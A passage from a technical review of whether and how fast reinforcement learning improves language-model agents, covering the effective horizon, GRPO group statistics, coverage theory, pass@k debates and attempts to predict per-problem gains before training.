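SQIRL first collects m attempts of random play. It trains a network to predict, from the state and action at step 1, how much reward followed. The network can give sensible predictions for states that resemble earlier ones, so SQIRL need not visit any state twice. With k = 1, the policy for step 1 takes the action with the highest prediction. SQIRL then fixes that policy, collects new attempts that follow it for one step and play randomly afterwards, and learns step 2 in the same way. For larger k, it trains further predictors that assume the agent will choose the action with the highest prediction at each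 of the next k − 1 steps.

The definition of the effective horizon changes too, since the old one depends on GORP. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, and Δ_k is the smallest gap in Q^k between the best action and the next best in any state, then

H̄_k = k + log_A(1/Δ_k²)

if the environment is k-QVI-solvable, and infinity otherwise. The stochastic effective horizon H̄ is the smallest H̄_k. With two actions, k = 1 and a smallest gap of 1/8, H̄_1 is 1 + log₂(64) = 7. For the 20-step lock, the lowest value comes from k = 20 and is 20, which agrees with the earlier result.

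In the simpler cases, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that SQIRL needs on the order of kT³A^H̄_k × d/ε steps, ignoring logarithms. d measures the complexity of the function the network has to learn, and ε is how far the learned policy's average reward may fall below the best possible. The exponential factor again depends on the effective horizon rather than the episode length. The proof assumes the network predicts well on situations like those in its training data, which is usually true of neural networks.

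To test this, they added *sticky actions* to the BRIDGE environments, so that at each step the environment had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the one the agent chose. Within five million steps, PPO solved 96 of the 155 environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. Among environments that both algorithms in a pair solved, the rank correlation of their training times was 0.83 for SQIRL and PPO, 0.56 for SQIRL and DQN, and 0.48 for PPO and DQN.

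SQIRL explores only at random and looks at most five steps ahead, so its success suggests that most of the environments that deep RL can solve have short effective horizons, even with randomness. It is weaker evidence that the effective horizon can forecast what will be learned, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried every k from 1 to 5 for each environment and searched for the smallest m that worked. They could do this only by running the algorithm repeatedly until it succeeded. This tuning makes the 85% less impressive. It also makes the zero more impressive, because SQIRL had many chances to solve an environment that the other algorithms had failed to solve.

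### Where the measure stops working

Calculating the effective horizon can take longer than training the agent. Laidlaw and colleagues used up to 128 processor threads and 500 gigabytes of memory, and building the tables for the calculation took from under a minute to about five days per environment. A full training run of PPO or DQN generally took two to eight hours, so for the largest environments, running PPO was a faster way to find out whether it would succeed.

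The need for tables also limited which environments BRIDGE could include. Atari games and Procgen levels could have at most 100 million states, and some Atari games exceeded that within ten steps. Most Atari agents in BRIDGE chose only two actions per second of play, and 49 of the 67 Atari environments cover 15 seconds or less. In longer, deterministic versions of seven Atari games, with up to 27,000 steps, GORP scored higher than both PPO and DQN in two games and higher than one of them in three more. But nobody could calculate the effective horizon of these games, so these results show only that GORP remains competitive over long attempts.

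For modern agents, GORP's inability to generalize is a more serious limitation. For the first 30 steps of Pong, the effective horizon predicts that learning will take about 5 billion steps, and GORP took more than 80 million. PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to hit the ball once and reused the skill in later rounds, while GORP had to relearn it each time. The repair agent of the first section trains on thousands of bugs, and what it learns from one project should help with others. An effective horizon calculated for a single bug would not account for this and would probably overstate the task's difficulty.

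The BRIDGE result may also be circular, because Laidlaw and colleagues developed the effective horizon after noticing in BRIDGE that random play often reveals the best action, then tested it on BRIDGE. Their Effective Horizon Challenge comes closer to a real prediction. PPO's success rate there was 19%, compared with 61% in BRIDGE, and DQN's was 28%, compared with 75%. This is good evidence that a long effective horizon makes failure likely, but it does not test whether the measure can be used to pick out the easy environments in a mixed set, which a forecaster of new tasks would need to do.

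### Estimating it for a language-model agent

Language-model agents fit the same mathematical framework as game-playing agents. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), for example, describes their tasks with states, actions and rewards, where each action is a piece of text and the reward arrives only at the end. But GORP is hard to apply to these tasks because there are so many possible actions. If a repair agent could choose among a million commands, GORP would have to try all of them at every step, even with k = 1.

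A practical estimate would therefore have to sample actions from the model. One could save the project's state at several points in an attempt and sample perhaps four different next commands from the model at each point. The model would then finish the attempt many times from each command, and the average result for each command would estimate its Q-value under the model's own policy. A large gap between the averages means that the better command is easy to identify in training. To check that it really is better, one could repeat the comparison with a stronger model finishing the attempts. If this reverses the order, the first model is in the kind of trap described earlier, where clumsy play favours the wrong action.

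The number of rollouts needed depends mainly on the gap between the actions' success rates. With the rates of 40% and 10% from the first section's example, about 15 rollouts per action are enough to make the difference twice its standard error. If the rates were 10% and 8%, reaching the same ratio would take about 1,600 rollouts per action.

A survey of 100 repair tasks, with five saved points per task, four commands per point and 15 rollouts per command, would take 30,000 partial attempts. If the saved points are spread evenly and the system can restore them directly, this is equivalent to about 15,000 full attempts, compared with the 24,000 that Li and colleagues used in each of their main training runs. If the system had to repeat all the earlier commands to reach each saved point, the survey would take the equivalent of about 30,000 full attempts. It would detect only large gaps, and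 it would be worthwhile only if it informed a much larger run or several runs.

Running GORP on a single task would take almost as much compute as training. For a pass-or-fail task of 50 steps, suppose the model still succeeds at least 5% of the time after any command that leaves success possible. The formula for such tasks gives ln(100)/0.05, or about 92, rollouts per command. With four commands at each of 50 steps, the total is about 18,400 rollouts for one bug. The calculation also assumes that a command always has the same result and that at least one of the four is correct, neither of which is certain.

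The result would be awkward to state as a number of steps. An effective horizon of about 4.3 corresponds to 92 rollouts with four candidate commands, but with eight it falls to 3.2, even though the work per step doubles. Comparing tasks by the total number of rollouts they need would avoid this.

A brief search found no published attempt to estimate the effective horizon for a language-model agent, and no independent critique of the measure. The closest work is by Li and colleagues and in *Elastic Horizon* (2026). Li and colleagues restore saved states and compare the outcomes of different actions, but they do this to improve training, usually with too few replays per decision to estimate a gap. *Elastic Horizon* looks for the number of turns beyond which a longer attempt no longer improves training. A fixed limit of 50 turns helped on AppWorld, where tasks span several simulated apps, but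 made training unstable on BFCL, a benchmark of calls to software tools. That number is useful for setting a turn limit, but it differs from the effective horizon. A task might need only three turns and still have a long effective horizon if all three commands had to be exactly right before any reward appeared.

For pass-or-fail tasks, the model's ordinary pass rate from the start of the task may provide most of the same information with much less compute. The formula for these tasks depends on the model only through its lowest chance of success from any position where success is still possible. The pass rate is a rough substitute for that chance, and measuring it with 16 full attempts per task would take 1,600 attempts for the same 100 tasks. The two can differ, since a model that repairs 30% of bugs may almost never recover from one particular bad edit. Restarting from saved states would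 be most useful where the environment gives partial credit, because a pass rate doesn't show that the model's own rollouts favour the wrong action.

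## What changes when the agent starts from a pretrained language model?

A language model pretrained on large amounts of code can often repair some bugs before any reinforcement learning. The *base model*, which is the model that a training run starts from, fills both roles that random play has in the theory of the effective horizon. It generates the first attempts the algorithm learns from, and it completes the attempts that show whether an early action was good. A forecaster therefore needs to know how often the base model succeeds and whether its successes differ from its failures in ways that training can reinforce.

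Pretraining can also make a task harder. In a small test in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), an agent had to press coloured buttons in the right order. The base model found the code green, blue, red in 60% of attempts, and GRPO raised this to 100% within eight updates. For red, red, green, even groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the success rate stayed at zero. An agent pressing the three colours at random would find either code about once in 27 attempts, so the model's habits, perhaps a tendency to avoid repeating a colour, made it worse than random play on the second code.

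### The arithmetic of a group

GRPO learns from a task only when a group contains both successes and failures. For G independent attempts with pass rate p, the chance of such a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The subtracted terms are the chances that every attempt succeeds and that every attempt fails. When successes are rare, the result is close to G × p, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, so a task the model solves half as often gives a signal about half as often. For groups of 16, the numbers are as follows.

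| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group | Average attempts until the first success | Chance of any success in 60 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 100 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,000 | 62% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 10,000 | 9% |

The last column assumes that the run returns to the task 60 times and that the pass rate stays the same until the first success. Some runs use each task only once, as Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes for a coding agent. In such a run, a task with a pass rate of 0.1% would have a 1.6% chance of contributing anything to training. Otherwise, the agent could improve on it only through what it learned from other tasks.

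Larger groups are more likely to contain both successes and failures, but they don't make successes more frequent. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a group of 256 attempts has a 23% chance of being mixed, and a success still takes 1,000 attempts on average. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a run on 64,000 prompts, with eight attempts at each, in which the model went through long stretches of training without one correct attempt at many of the hard prompts. This problem was worse for weaker models. *DAPO* (2025) discards groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. This made training faster, but filtering cannot produce a success on a task that the model never solves.

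Tasks also stop giving a signal once the model masters them. For groups of eight attempts, *ThinkPrior* (2026) calculates that 99% are mixed when the pass rate is 50%, but only 34% when it is 5% or 95%. In a simulation with 6,000 tasks, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) found that uniform groups became more common during training because the model was solving more tasks on every attempt. A falling share of mixed groups can therefore mean that the model is improving.

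### What a success has to contain

A group with both successes and failures always produces an update, but the model may learn nothing useful from it. Suppose one of 16 attempts in a group succeeds. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the success counts as +3.75 and each failure as −0.25. In a group with eight successes, each success counts as +0.97. The squares of the 16 numbers add up to 15 in both cases. *ThinkPrior* shows that, by this measure, a task's difficulty affects how often it gives a signal but not the signal's size.

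A rare success thus gets almost four times the weight of an ordinary one. GRPO reinforces the repair agent's commands just as strongly whether it succeeded through a good habit, such as reproducing the bug before editing, or because an unreliable test happened to pass. The effects of lucky successes tend to cancel out over many groups, but a task with a pass rate of 0.1% may produce only one success in the whole run.

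Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked whether a base model's rare successes in mathematics were lucky guesses. For problems the model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, they read the responses that reached the correct answer. The model had produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 such problems in a school-level set, and for five of the six they could judge in a harder competition set. Most of these problems therefore had at least one sound solution that reinforcement learning could reinforce.

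### Coverage, and what a better algorithm could change

GRPO waits for successes to turn up. Could a cleverer algorithm do much better when the base model rarely succeeds? Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied this using *coverage*, which is how much probability the base model gives to good responses. They take the best policy, π*, to be the one that maximizes

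average reward − β × (distance from the base model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the base model. The coverage coefficient is then

C = max over x and y of π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)

where x is a task and y a complete response. If the best policy produces a certain repair half of the time and the base model produces it once in 10,000 attempts, the ratio for that repair is 5,000. A large C means poor coverage.

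The theory separately counts the responses that the algorithm draws from the model and the responses that it has scored. The main theorem covers algorithms that work on every problem with a coverage coefficient of up to C. Such an algorithm must either have at least an eighth of all possible responses scored or draw a number of responses at least proportional to the smallest of C, e^(1/(2β)) and e^(β²d/2), where d is the number of features through which training can adjust the model. Rewards are scaled so that they differ by at most 1. When d is large, only the first two quantities matter.

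In the proof, only one of many responses has high reward, and the algorithm must find it. It can either search for settings of the model that make this response likely, which takes time exponential in d, or sample from the base model until the response appears, which takes roughly C samples.

An algorithm can handle poor coverage without scoring more responses. Foster and colleagues present one, SpannerSampling, which draws many responses but scores only the informative ones. The number of samples grows in proportion to C, while the number of scores does not depend on C. This would be valuable for a repair agent whose test suite takes an hour to run. Simpler methods that score whatever the current policy produces can need more samples and more scores as C grows. GRPO explores this way, so it probably has the same weakness.

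The theorem assumes that the model can represent the best policy and that training adjusts the model's probabilities through a fixed set of features, as it would if it changed only the last layer of a neural network. The penalty limits C by stopping the best policy from moving too far from the starting model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, C cannot exceed e^10, or about 22,000. The result is a worst case built from a single task. It proves that no algorithm can always avoid the extra work caused by poor coverage, but a particular task may need less, for instance if easier tasks teach the same skill. C depends on the best policy, which nobody knows before training, so a forecaster has to use the pass rate instead.

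Coverage of a whole attempt can be very poor even when coverage of each step is good. Suppose the best policy takes one particular command at each of 50 steps, and the base model chooses each correct command 80% of the time. The base model gets all 50 right about once in 70,000 attempts, so C is about 70,000, but the ratio at each step is only 1.25. Foster and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, the work an algorithm needs depends on the step-level ratio instead of the ratio for the whole response if the algorithm can return to intermediate states and explore from there. A long task on which the base model never succeeds may therefore be much closer to learnable than you would guess from its pass rate, if the environment can save and restore its state.

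### Do trained models solve anything new?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can reach solutions that the base model practically never produces. Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that others had trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but that the models also lost the ability to find some others.

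Later work has found similar patterns. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised the pass rate of a 14-billion-parameter model by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that the trained models' lead on factual questions shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. Training had mostly made it easier to retrieve facts the models already contained.

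One objection is that these runs were too short and the tasks too familiar. The usual counterexample is ProRL, a long training programme for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its developers reported that the trained model learned puzzles on which the base model did poorly. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of the ProRL model on 3,404 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved.

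The results behind these totals vary widely between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised the single-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, although the base model reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the single-attempt rate rose from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% of the questions and the trained model only 30%. On three other puzzles, the trained model still led at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues report. Long training therefore added some abilities, more often on puzzles and other non-mathematical tasks than in mathematics, but it removed more than it added.

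### Learning from no successes at all

If the base model never succeeds at a task, GRPO cannot learn from a pass-or-fail reward, but it might learn from a finer one. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this with Manufactoria, a game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a new programming language and new puzzles for the game, so the model could not have seen solutions during pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. After training on 742 other puzzles from the same family, it solved all 100.

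The model learned nothing when it was trained with a pass-or-fail reward from the start. When it earned credit for each test its program passed, its reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, but it produced almost no complete solutions. Sun and colleagues then continued training this model with the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 more steps it solved under 1% of the puzzles, then it suddenly began to solve nearly all of them. The partial credit had apparently made complete solutions just common enough for GRPO to find.

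Partial credit does not always teach a model to complete a task. On a graph-search task where the base model never succeeded, *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried methods that reward intermediate progress, encourage varied attempts or assign credit to individual steps. All of them failed, but adding easier examples to the training set worked. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that dense, accurate rewards let models learn what they could not learn from a sparse reward. However, a deliberately handicapped model raised its average partial reward to about 0.6 and still produced no exact solution. The equivalent for the repair agent would be passing more and more tests without ever completing a repair.

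Differences in how familiar the tasks are to the model explain part of the disagreement. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains in pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the training problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Most standard mathematics problems don't meet the first condition, because the base model can already solve them with enough attempts and has little room to improve. Sun and colleagues designed their puzzles to meet the first condition, and partial credit helped meet the second.

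### Finishing, reliability and reach

Another part of the disagreement comes from limits on the length of an answer. A model that runs out of room scores zero, even if it was about to reach the right result. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the base models they came from. The base models already wrote out long chains of reasoning. Yang divided each change in the pass rate into three parts:

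- *Finishing* is the part that comes from completing more answers within the limit.
- *Reliability* is the part that comes from being right more often once an answer is complete.
- *Reach* is the part that comes from problems on which the base model completed eight attempts and got all eight wrong. Yang subtracts what the base model scores on problems where the trained model did the same, because eight attempts can easily miss a solution by chance.

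Leaving reach aside, the pass rate is the share of attempts that finish multiplied by the share of finished attempts that are right. Suppose the base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right, for a pass rate of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 52% of those right, for a pass rate of about 47%. Yang's formula for finishing multiplies the change in the finishing rate by the new accuracy, which gives 0.30 × 0.52, or 15.6 points. Reliability contributes the old finishing rate multiplied by the change in accuracy, 0.60 × 0.02, or 1.2 points. Someone who saw only the pass rate might think the model had become much better at solving problems, when it had mainly learned to be brief enough to finish.

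This happened often under tight limits, and finishing made up 82% of the change at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Yang looked at the problems on which training had improved both finishing and scores at the 4,000-token limit. At that limit, the base models scored 44% and the trained models 68%, but the base models scored 80% when they had 64,000 tokens. When the limit left enough room to finish, most of the gain came from reliability. In the 16 models whose base models usually finished within the token limit used in training, reliability added an average of 3.2 points on physics problems and finishing added 0.2.

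Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems, and it averaged 0.3 points on the main physics set. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. Given 56 more attempts at each of 121 of these, the base model solved 87. After further checks, only five of the 144 looked like real new physics. Even where training made a model right more often, the model seemed to use steps that the base model could already produce. In 26 cases where one step decided the result, a language model searching the base model's other attempts found the step every time. In 17 of them, the base model had stated the step in wrong attempts without carrying it through.

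The estimate of reach depends on strict choices. If the base model never solved a problem but left any of its eight attempts unfinished, Yang does not count the trained model's success as reach. Such problems account for between a tenth and a third of the gains. Counting them would raise the reach of ProRL's second version to 6.7 points but leave most of the others below 2. Four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters had more reach than any smaller model. Part of this difference came from correct answers that the automatic grader had rejected because of their format, so it is unclear whether reach grows with size.

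### Evidence from agents

These results concern models that write a single answer. Yue and colleagues suggested that training over many turns might extend a model's abilities further, and an agent does get feedback that it can act on before it answers. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. They then gave the base and trained models 64 attempts at each question, with up to five searches per attempt. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 of 100 and the base model 77. The trained model solved five questions that the base model had failed, and failed one that the base model had solved. On mathematics problems without the tool, it gained three and lost three.

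Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do on tasks that need a sequence of searches, but five gains and one loss are weak evidence for this. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Questions whose two searches did not depend on each other also had five gains and one loss, so the results do not show that the improvement depended on searching in sequence. The combined ten gains and two losses are better evidence that training added some ability on search tasks.

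*KARL* (2026) reports a larger difference for a search agent built on the open model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in 16. In another experiment, the developers removed from the training set every question that the base model had failed 16 times in a row. The trained agent then solved 37.2% of these questions at least once in 16 attempts. Some of this may be luck, since a model with a true pass rate of 5% fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time. Giving the base model another 16 attempts would show how much. The result still suggests that an agent can improve on tasks that gave it no training signal by training on other tasks. By contrast, when Yang repeatedly trained a model on 60 hard physics problems, its success rate on them rose from 10% to 28% but did not improve on 293 other hard problems.

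Reinforcement learning may help a pretrained agent succeed more often by improving how it recovers from mistakes, even if its actions are otherwise no better. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that trained agents kept their lead over the base model on four benchmarks as the number of attempts grew. They then had the trained and base versions of a 4-billion-parameter model choose the next action from the same situations. The trained version chose better in only 47% of the situations in a programming task and 43% in a grid game. When the researchers inserted a mistake first, it chose better in about two-thirds of the situations. After such a mistake, it completed the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

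This fits the earlier calculation in which small differences at each step multiply over 50 steps. Zhu and colleagues found that the base model assigned the trained agent's individual actions almost the same probability as its own, but assigned the agent's complete attempts a far lower probability than the agent did. The comparison of complete attempts overstates the gap because it measures the chance of producing exactly the same text, including the reasoning, when many other texts would also complete the task. The trained agent's ability to recover from errors is stronger evidence, since a base model may recover too rarely to complete a long task.

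Recovery uses up turns, however. When turns were tightly limited, the trained agents' advantage shrank, and on some tasks the base model did better. A forecast for the repair agent therefore has to include the turn limit, because an agent trained under a generous limit may do poorly under a strict one.

Most of these models are small and open. The closest public evidence from a frontier-scale system in 2026 comes from Composer 2, which Cursor built from an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters. During training, both its average score and its best score over several attempts rose on tasks outside the training set. Cursor takes this as a sign that the model was learning to solve more tasks, but with few attempts, the best score also rises when a model becomes more reliable at tasks it could already solve. For example, if training lifts a task's pass rate from 5% to 30%, the chance of at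 least one success in eight attempts rises from 34% to 94%. Only a comparison with hundreds of attempts per task would separate the two explanations, and the makers of the strongest closed models do not appear to have published one.

To test how the base model affects the result, Cursor also gave a smaller model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then trained each version in the same way. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned more reward after it. Three versions are too few to establish a general rule, but the result agrees with the coverage theory.

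### How many failures count as "never"?

Zhai and colleagues define an agent's abilities as everything it can solve with unlimited attempts. By that definition, ordinary training could hardly add any. Wu and colleagues explain that a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, unless the sampling rules exclude it, so with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually write every solution. The disagreement is therefore about how many attempts to allow, which ranges from 8 in Yang's study to 16,384 in Wu and colleagues'.

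A base model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts would probably fail every time in a test with 128 attempts. If the trained model then solved the task half of the time, training would seem to have created a new ability. With 16,384 attempts, the base model would almost certainly succeed at least once, and the same training would seem only to have made it more reliable. For someone deciding whether to use the agent, the improvement is the same whichever test is used.

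The number of attempts in the training run matters most for a forecast. With 960 attempts at each task, a pass rate of 0.1% will probably yield a success, but a rate of 0.01% probably won't. If Yue and colleagues are right, the base model's pass@256 is a rough ceiling on the pass rate after training, though none of the six algorithms they compared came close to it. Sun and colleagues show that this ceiling can fail completely when the reward gives partial credit, and *KARL* suggests that it can also fail when other tasks in the training set teach the missing skill. Forecasting that a task will stay unsolved therefore requires information about the reward and the rest of the training set, as well as the base model's failures.

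It also needs enough failures. If a model fails a task 16 times in a row, its true pass rate could still be as high as 17% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, 95% of groups of 16 would be mixed, so GRPO could learn from nearly all of them. Ruling out a pass rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 failures in a row, which for the repair agent would all have to be on the same bug.

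## Can anyone tell before training which tasks will improve?

A task's starting pass rate shows how often it will give GRPO a mixed group to learn from, but the tasks with the most mixed groups don't necessarily improve the most. In the comparison of eighteen training runs mentioned in the first section, Duan tested how well pass rates and other early measurements predict each problem's improvement.

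The runs started from two models with 1.5 billion parameters each. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, here called the distilled model, had learned to reason by imitating long solutions from a stronger model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, here called the maths model, had specialised pretraining in mathematics but had not been trained to imitate such solutions. Different groups had trained these models further with different data and algorithms, in eight runs on the distilled model and ten on the maths model. Duan tested the starting and trained models on up to 1,532 competition problems, usually with 256 attempts per problem for each starting model and 64 for each trained one. The main analysis covers problems that the starting model solved at least once but in fewer than a tenth of its attempts, 156 for the distilled model and 249 for the maths model. The quantity to predict is the *gain*, the pass rate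 after training minus the pass rate before.

### How much is there to predict?

If a measurement has a correlation of 0.5 with the gains, it may be a poor predictor, or the gains may depend so much on chance that nothing could predict them better. To tell these apart, Duan calculates a *noise ceiling*, the highest correlation any predictor could be expected to reach.

The calculation starts by splitting the runs on one model into two halves. Duan averages each problem's gain within each half, correlates the two sets of averages, and repeats this for every possible split. The mean correlation is r. An average over all the runs is steadier than an average over half of them, so a standard correction raises r to a reliability

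R = 2r / (1 + r)

R is the share of the variation in average gains that comes from what the runs have in common. A perfect predictor of that common part would have a correlation of √R with the average gains, which is the ceiling. If r were 0.68, for example, R would be 0.81 and the ceiling 0.9.

For runs from unrelated groups, the ceiling was 0.89 on the distilled model and 0.90 on the maths model. It was also 0.89 on problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions, which are newer than the distilled model's training runs. Groups that used different data and algorithms therefore largely improved on the same problems, as long as they started from the same model.

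### What the starting model gives away

Duan then compared the ceiling with measurements that a forecaster could make before training. Several of them record the probability the starting model assigns to each token of a correct solution written by a larger model. The idea is that a model should improve on problems it is already close to solving. The table gives rank correlations with the average gain.

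| Measurement before training | Distilled model | Maths model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's pass rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average probability of the solution's tokens | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Probability of the whole solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Probability of its least likely token | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Number of tokens outside the model's top 16 choices | −0.51 | −0.10 |
| Larger related model's pass rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
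| All measurements combined | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling on the same problems | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The best measurement on the distilled model accounts for about 30% of the predictable variation (0.52² / 0.95²), and the best on the maths model accounts for about 24% (0.45² / 0.91²). Each share is the squared correlation divided by the squared ceiling. Combining the measurements did not improve the predictions, which suggests that they all capture much the same information.

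The starting pass rate predicted improvement especially poorly. This is partly because a narrow range of pass rates leaves little variation for a predictor to use, but the correlation was only 0.11 even on problems that the distilled model solved between 10% and 50% of the time. The best predictor was a larger model's pass rate, which shows whether models of that family can solve the problem. This measurement isn't available when forecasting for the largest model in a family.

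Reading the problems barely helped predict which ones would improve. Duan had a language model label each problem by topic, number of solution steps, need for a key insight and several other features. On the distilled model, a predictor using all these labels explained 2% of the predictable variation.

### Why the final score is easier to forecast

The same early measurements captured more than half of the predictable variation in final accuracy. This is because the final pass rate is the starting pass rate plus the gain, so a forecaster who knows the starting rate has part of the answer before predicting anything about training. On the distilled model, the starting pass rate correlated with each outcome as follows.

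| Starting pass rate | Correlation with final pass rate | Correlation with gain |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 10% to 50% | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Above 50% | 0.90 | −0.79 |

The last row shows that accurate predictions of final scores can be misleading about improvement. A problem that starts at 95% will almost certainly end with a high score, but it can gain at most five points, while one that starts at 55% can gain 45. In this range, a high starting pass rate predicts the final score very well but also indicates that training will add little.

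The same distinction matters for *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026), which proposes the starting model's pass@k as a test of whether reinforcement learning will work that needs little compute. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way and trained each copy with reinforcement learning. Copies with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it, on both school-level and competition-style mathematics. Pass@k is therefore useful for choosing which copy to train, since the copy with the highest score beforehand will probably have the highest score afterwards.

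It is less useful for predicting how much training will add. A 4-billion-parameter version started and finished higher than the smaller model, but its gains on the harder problems were no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the small model's pretraining increased the gains much more. Results from the earliest copies were also unpredictable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some training runs failed to improve while others from the same copy succeeded. Bansal and colleagues plotted only the successful runs, so the relationship they report doesn't account for the risk of failure.

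Earlier training can also change how reinforcement learning affects pass@k. In the same study, reinforcement learning raised pass@32 on school-level problems when applied directly to the pretrained model, but lowered it if the model had first learned from worked solutions. Zhai and colleagues found a related effect with their search agent: supervised training on the same data reduced the range of questions it could solve. A measurement on the pretrained model may therefore be a poor guide if the laboratory adds another stage of training before reinforcement learning.

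### Asking an earlier run

If runs on the same model improve the same problems, the results of one run should help predict the next. Duan held out each run in turn and predicted its gains from those of a single trained model from another group. The average correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.52 on the distilled model and 0.34 on the maths model, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for a formula combining all the early measurements. Predictions from the earlier run were also better than those from the best measurement of the starting model in 17 of the 18 cases.

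Some of this advantage came from shared measurement error. Duan calculated all the gains by subtracting the same estimate of the starting pass rate. If that estimate was too low for some problem, every run's gain on that problem would look too large, and the runs would seem to agree more than they did. When the starting rate was estimated from separate attempts for each side of the comparison, the earlier run's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28. The correlations were 0.28 and 0.16 for the best measurement of the starting model, and 0.28 and 0.21 for the larger model's pass rate. The earlier run was still the best guide, but by a smaller margin.

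Using more earlier runs improves the forecast, up to a point. On the distilled model, averaging two other runs instead of one raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.62, but averaging four raised it only to 0.66, and seven to 0.67. This comparison allowed related runs and did not separate the baselines. The correlation levels off because only about 45% of the variation in a single run's gains was common to all eight runs. Even perfect knowledge of the common part would give a correlation of about √0.45, or 0.67. Forecasts of which tasks usually improve can therefore be much more accurate than forecasts of which tasks will improve in a particular run.

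The method also needs a run on the right starting model. The correlation of only 0.25 between the two models' gains, mentioned in the first section, comes from 152 problems that both models sometimes solved, but no more than half the time. On the same problems, the gains from different runs on the same model agreed strongly. The problems that last year's model improved on may therefore be a poor guide to what this year's will learn, unless the two models are similar enough to improve on the same problems. Duan compared two models with very different histories, so the correlation between successive versions of one model could be higher.

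### Problems that resist training despite some successes

In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) report that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) do not improve on many hard problems, even ones they sometimes solve. They trained three small models on mathematics, three times each, and followed the problems that the model had initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if, in all three runs, the model solved it at least once during training but still solved it in under 10% of 32 attempts at the end.

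| Share of hard problems | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 21.9% | 16.7% |
| Learnable | 25.6% | 31.6% | 14.2% |
| No success in at least one run | 23.5% | 37.7% | 47.2% |

The remaining 9% to 22% of hard problems were learnable in some runs and unlearnable in others.

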